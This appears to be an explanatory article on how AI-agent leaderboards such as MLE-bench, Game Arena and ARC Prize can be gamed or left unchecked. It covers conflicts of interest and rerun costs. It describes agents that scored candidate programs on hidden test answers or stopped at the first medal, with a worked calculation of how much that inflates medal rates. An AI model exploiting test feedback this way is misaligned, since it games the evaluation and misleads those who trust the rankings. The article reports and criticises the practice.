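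MLE-bench is a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions that OpenAI adapted to test AI agents. An agent trains a model, submits predictions and earns a medal if its score would have earned one on Kaggle. The leaderboard ranks agents by the share of competitions in which they win any medal.

Kaggle does not release the hidden test answers, so OpenAI's *MLE-bench* provides scripts that split each competition's public training data into new training and test sets. Entrants run these scripts and the scoring program on their own machines, then send OpenAI the results. Because entrants have the test answers while their agents work, the rankings are reliable only if they keep those answers from the agents.

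In *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, hundredwz (February 2026) submitted LoongFlow, an agent that had won medals in 62.66% of the MLE-Bench competitions. A commenter, AtrixTang, objected that LoongFlow scored each new program on the test answers and used the result to decide which programs to develop further. AtrixTang wanted such entries moved to a separate leaderboard. Another commenter pointed out that nobody could tell whether entrants with unpublished code were doing the same.

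Joe Needham, a maintainer of the benchmark, replied that entrants did not have to publish their code or full methods, although the leaderboard showed whether code was available. He accepted the entry on 20 February. OpenAI then added a "Known Leakage" column that marked LoongFlow and the leading entry, Disarray. It later moved both entries to a separate table.

In March, a user argued in issue 138 of OpenAI's GitHub repository that this penalised teams for being open. According to the issue, published code showed that Famou-Agent, still on the main leaderboard, also used test scores to choose between programs. Its team had said that the agent used only a separate validation set. Leeroo, also on the main leaderboard, used the test results differently.

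Leeroo's system, described in *KAPSO* (Nadafian, Mohammadshahi and Yazdani, 2026), repeatedly writes, runs and improves programs. *MARS* (2026), a paper on a rival agent, compares set-ups and lists Leeroo's stopping rule, which ended a run early if the scoring program awarded it any medal.

Even this yes-or-no signal can raise the medal rate a lot. Suppose an agent writes ten programs, each with an independent 10% chance of a medal, and has no way to tell which is best. If it submits one at random, it wins a medal 10% of the time. If it stops at the first medal, its chance is:

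1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

In practice, the programs would resemble each other and the agent would have some idea of which were good, so the gain would be smaller. LoongFlow used more detailed feedback, but the leaderboard counts only medals, so a medal signal gives an agent the information it needs to raise that count.

Issue 138 proposed a single leaderboard with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and use of test results. Some teams had used one older GPU and others two much faster H100s, with time limits from 12 to 36 hours. But only 15 of the 28 main entries had published a complete program, so many of the new columns would have relied on entrants' own statements. The separate leaderboard AtrixTang proposed would have had the same weakness. Neither proposal would have prevented entrants from having the test answers.

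A later entry shows how hard it is to check such results from outside. In *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung submitted what would have been the top result. Other users noticed that the agent had won a medal in a competition where no other agent had, and that its checking tool ran the full scoring program instead of OpenAI's version, which hides the score. BenMyoung replied that the tool returned only whether a file was valid, but declined to release the logs. After a month of questions, the users still could not tell what the agent had seen.

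Another entrant, warlockee (2026), reports in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* that the maintainers paused submissions on 24 April. That entry begins with a declaration that the harness showed the agent no signals from the test set. The declaration makes the rule clear, but it is self-reported.

OpenAI plans to archive the leaderboard and replace it after fixing known flaws in the tasks. Four of the 75 competitions give away test answers or information that makes a near-perfect score easy. One asks for predictions of whether people who request a free pizza from strangers online will get it, but its data includes a field that names the giver if there was one. These four could add 5.3 percentage points to a medal rate. OpenAI had postponed the repairs because they would have invalidated existing results.

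Some researchers run their own comparisons. *MARS* tested three agents on identical machines with one GPU each. *Praxist* (2026) ran all its tests on the same hardware pool and did not compare the results with the public leaderboard. Using the same hardware removes differences in equipment, but the researchers are still testing their own agent against its rivals.

### Can Google rank its own models fairly?

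Google owns Kaggle, and its AI lab, Google DeepMind, launched Game Arena with Kaggle. In February 2026, Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called the arena "independent". At the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. In November, Google's models again took the top two places in the combined ranking.

Google defends the arena's rankings by saying that each one is based on many matches and that anyone can inspect the open-source game environments and harnesses. Outsiders can therefore read the instructions given to each model and look for unfair treatment. Games also have clear winners, so Google's staff do not have to judge the quality of an answer.

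But playing more matches reduces only the effect of luck. If a harness suits Gemini, playing a thousand matches instead of ten will measure that advantage more precisely. In ARC Prize's tests, Gemini 4 Argon's score differed by nearly 48 points between two harnesses. In Game Arena's combined ranking, Gemini 4 Argon was only 5 Elo points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, so even a small advantage from the harness could have put it ahead.

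Google can also influence the result by choosing the games. Its developers might learn about a new game before their rivals do, and published code would not reveal this. There is no evidence that Google has chosen games to favour Gemini, and the November ranking left out Werewolf, which Gemini models had led earlier in the year. But Google would have a stronger case that the ranking is fair if outsiders chose the games and approved the harness settings before anyone saw the results.

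An outsider with access to the models can rerun part of the ranking. At the average price of about $3.40 per match outside poker, 40 matches between two models would cost around $136, and several times as much for the most expensive models. For evenly matched models, the win rate would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to expose a badly wrong rating but too large to check a narrow lead. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the whole November ranking, and some of the models may no longer be available in the same version.

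ARC Prize has a milder conflict of interest, since five AI labs donated money to develop ARC-AGI-3. Under its policy, donors get no access to hidden tasks or future designs and cannot delay a result. Staff who own shares in a lab, or are negotiating a job there, must stay out of decisions about testing it. A panel of academics reviews the methods but not every result. Google could set up a similar panel, but it cannot stay out of decisions about its own platform as an individual employee can.

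### Checks before prizes are paid

Hosts can check the winners' submissions more thoroughly than the rest. In 2026, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions to the two ARC Prize contests on Kaggle, too many for anyone to read the code behind each one.

Even rerunning a few entries can be expensive. In a small trial contest in 2025, the *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, ARC Prize planned to run only about the top ten agents on private games. Each could use up to eight hours and just under $1,000 of commercial model calls. Ten such runs could have cost nearly $10,000, more than the $7,500 in prizes. The hosts chose the ten partly by public score, so an agent that was better at new games could have missed the private test.

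A rerun can confirm that an entry followed the rules on time and computing power. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes a leading agent, OB-1, whose score came from a run with the wrong time limits. The organisers asked for new results with the correct limits, and OB-1 regained first place. But rerunning the winning PetFinder.my program on the same data would not have exposed the cheating, because it would have produced the same score. A host needs new data or someone who reads the code closely to catch such cheating.

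Publishing the winning code lets competitors do some of this reading, and they have a strong reason to look for cheating. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* removes entrants who qualify for a prize but do not publish their solutions. Winners therefore give up any commercial advantage from keeping their methods secret. Dalpha, the company behind BenMyoung's entry, did not want to publish its agent's inner workings because it uses the same components in its business. A publication rule would keep such companies out or force them to enter something less valuable.

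In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, Štefánik and colleagues require a technical report of one or two pages and, after the deadline, check that entries followed the rules. They expect 20 to 40 strong submissions, so the reports would total at most 80 pages. Rerunning just one entry could take up to 240 GPU-hours, at an hour on eight GPUs for each of the 30 hidden problems. Reviewers can quickly learn from a short report what a team believes it did and where to look in the code, but they cannot confirm from the report alone that the program works as described.
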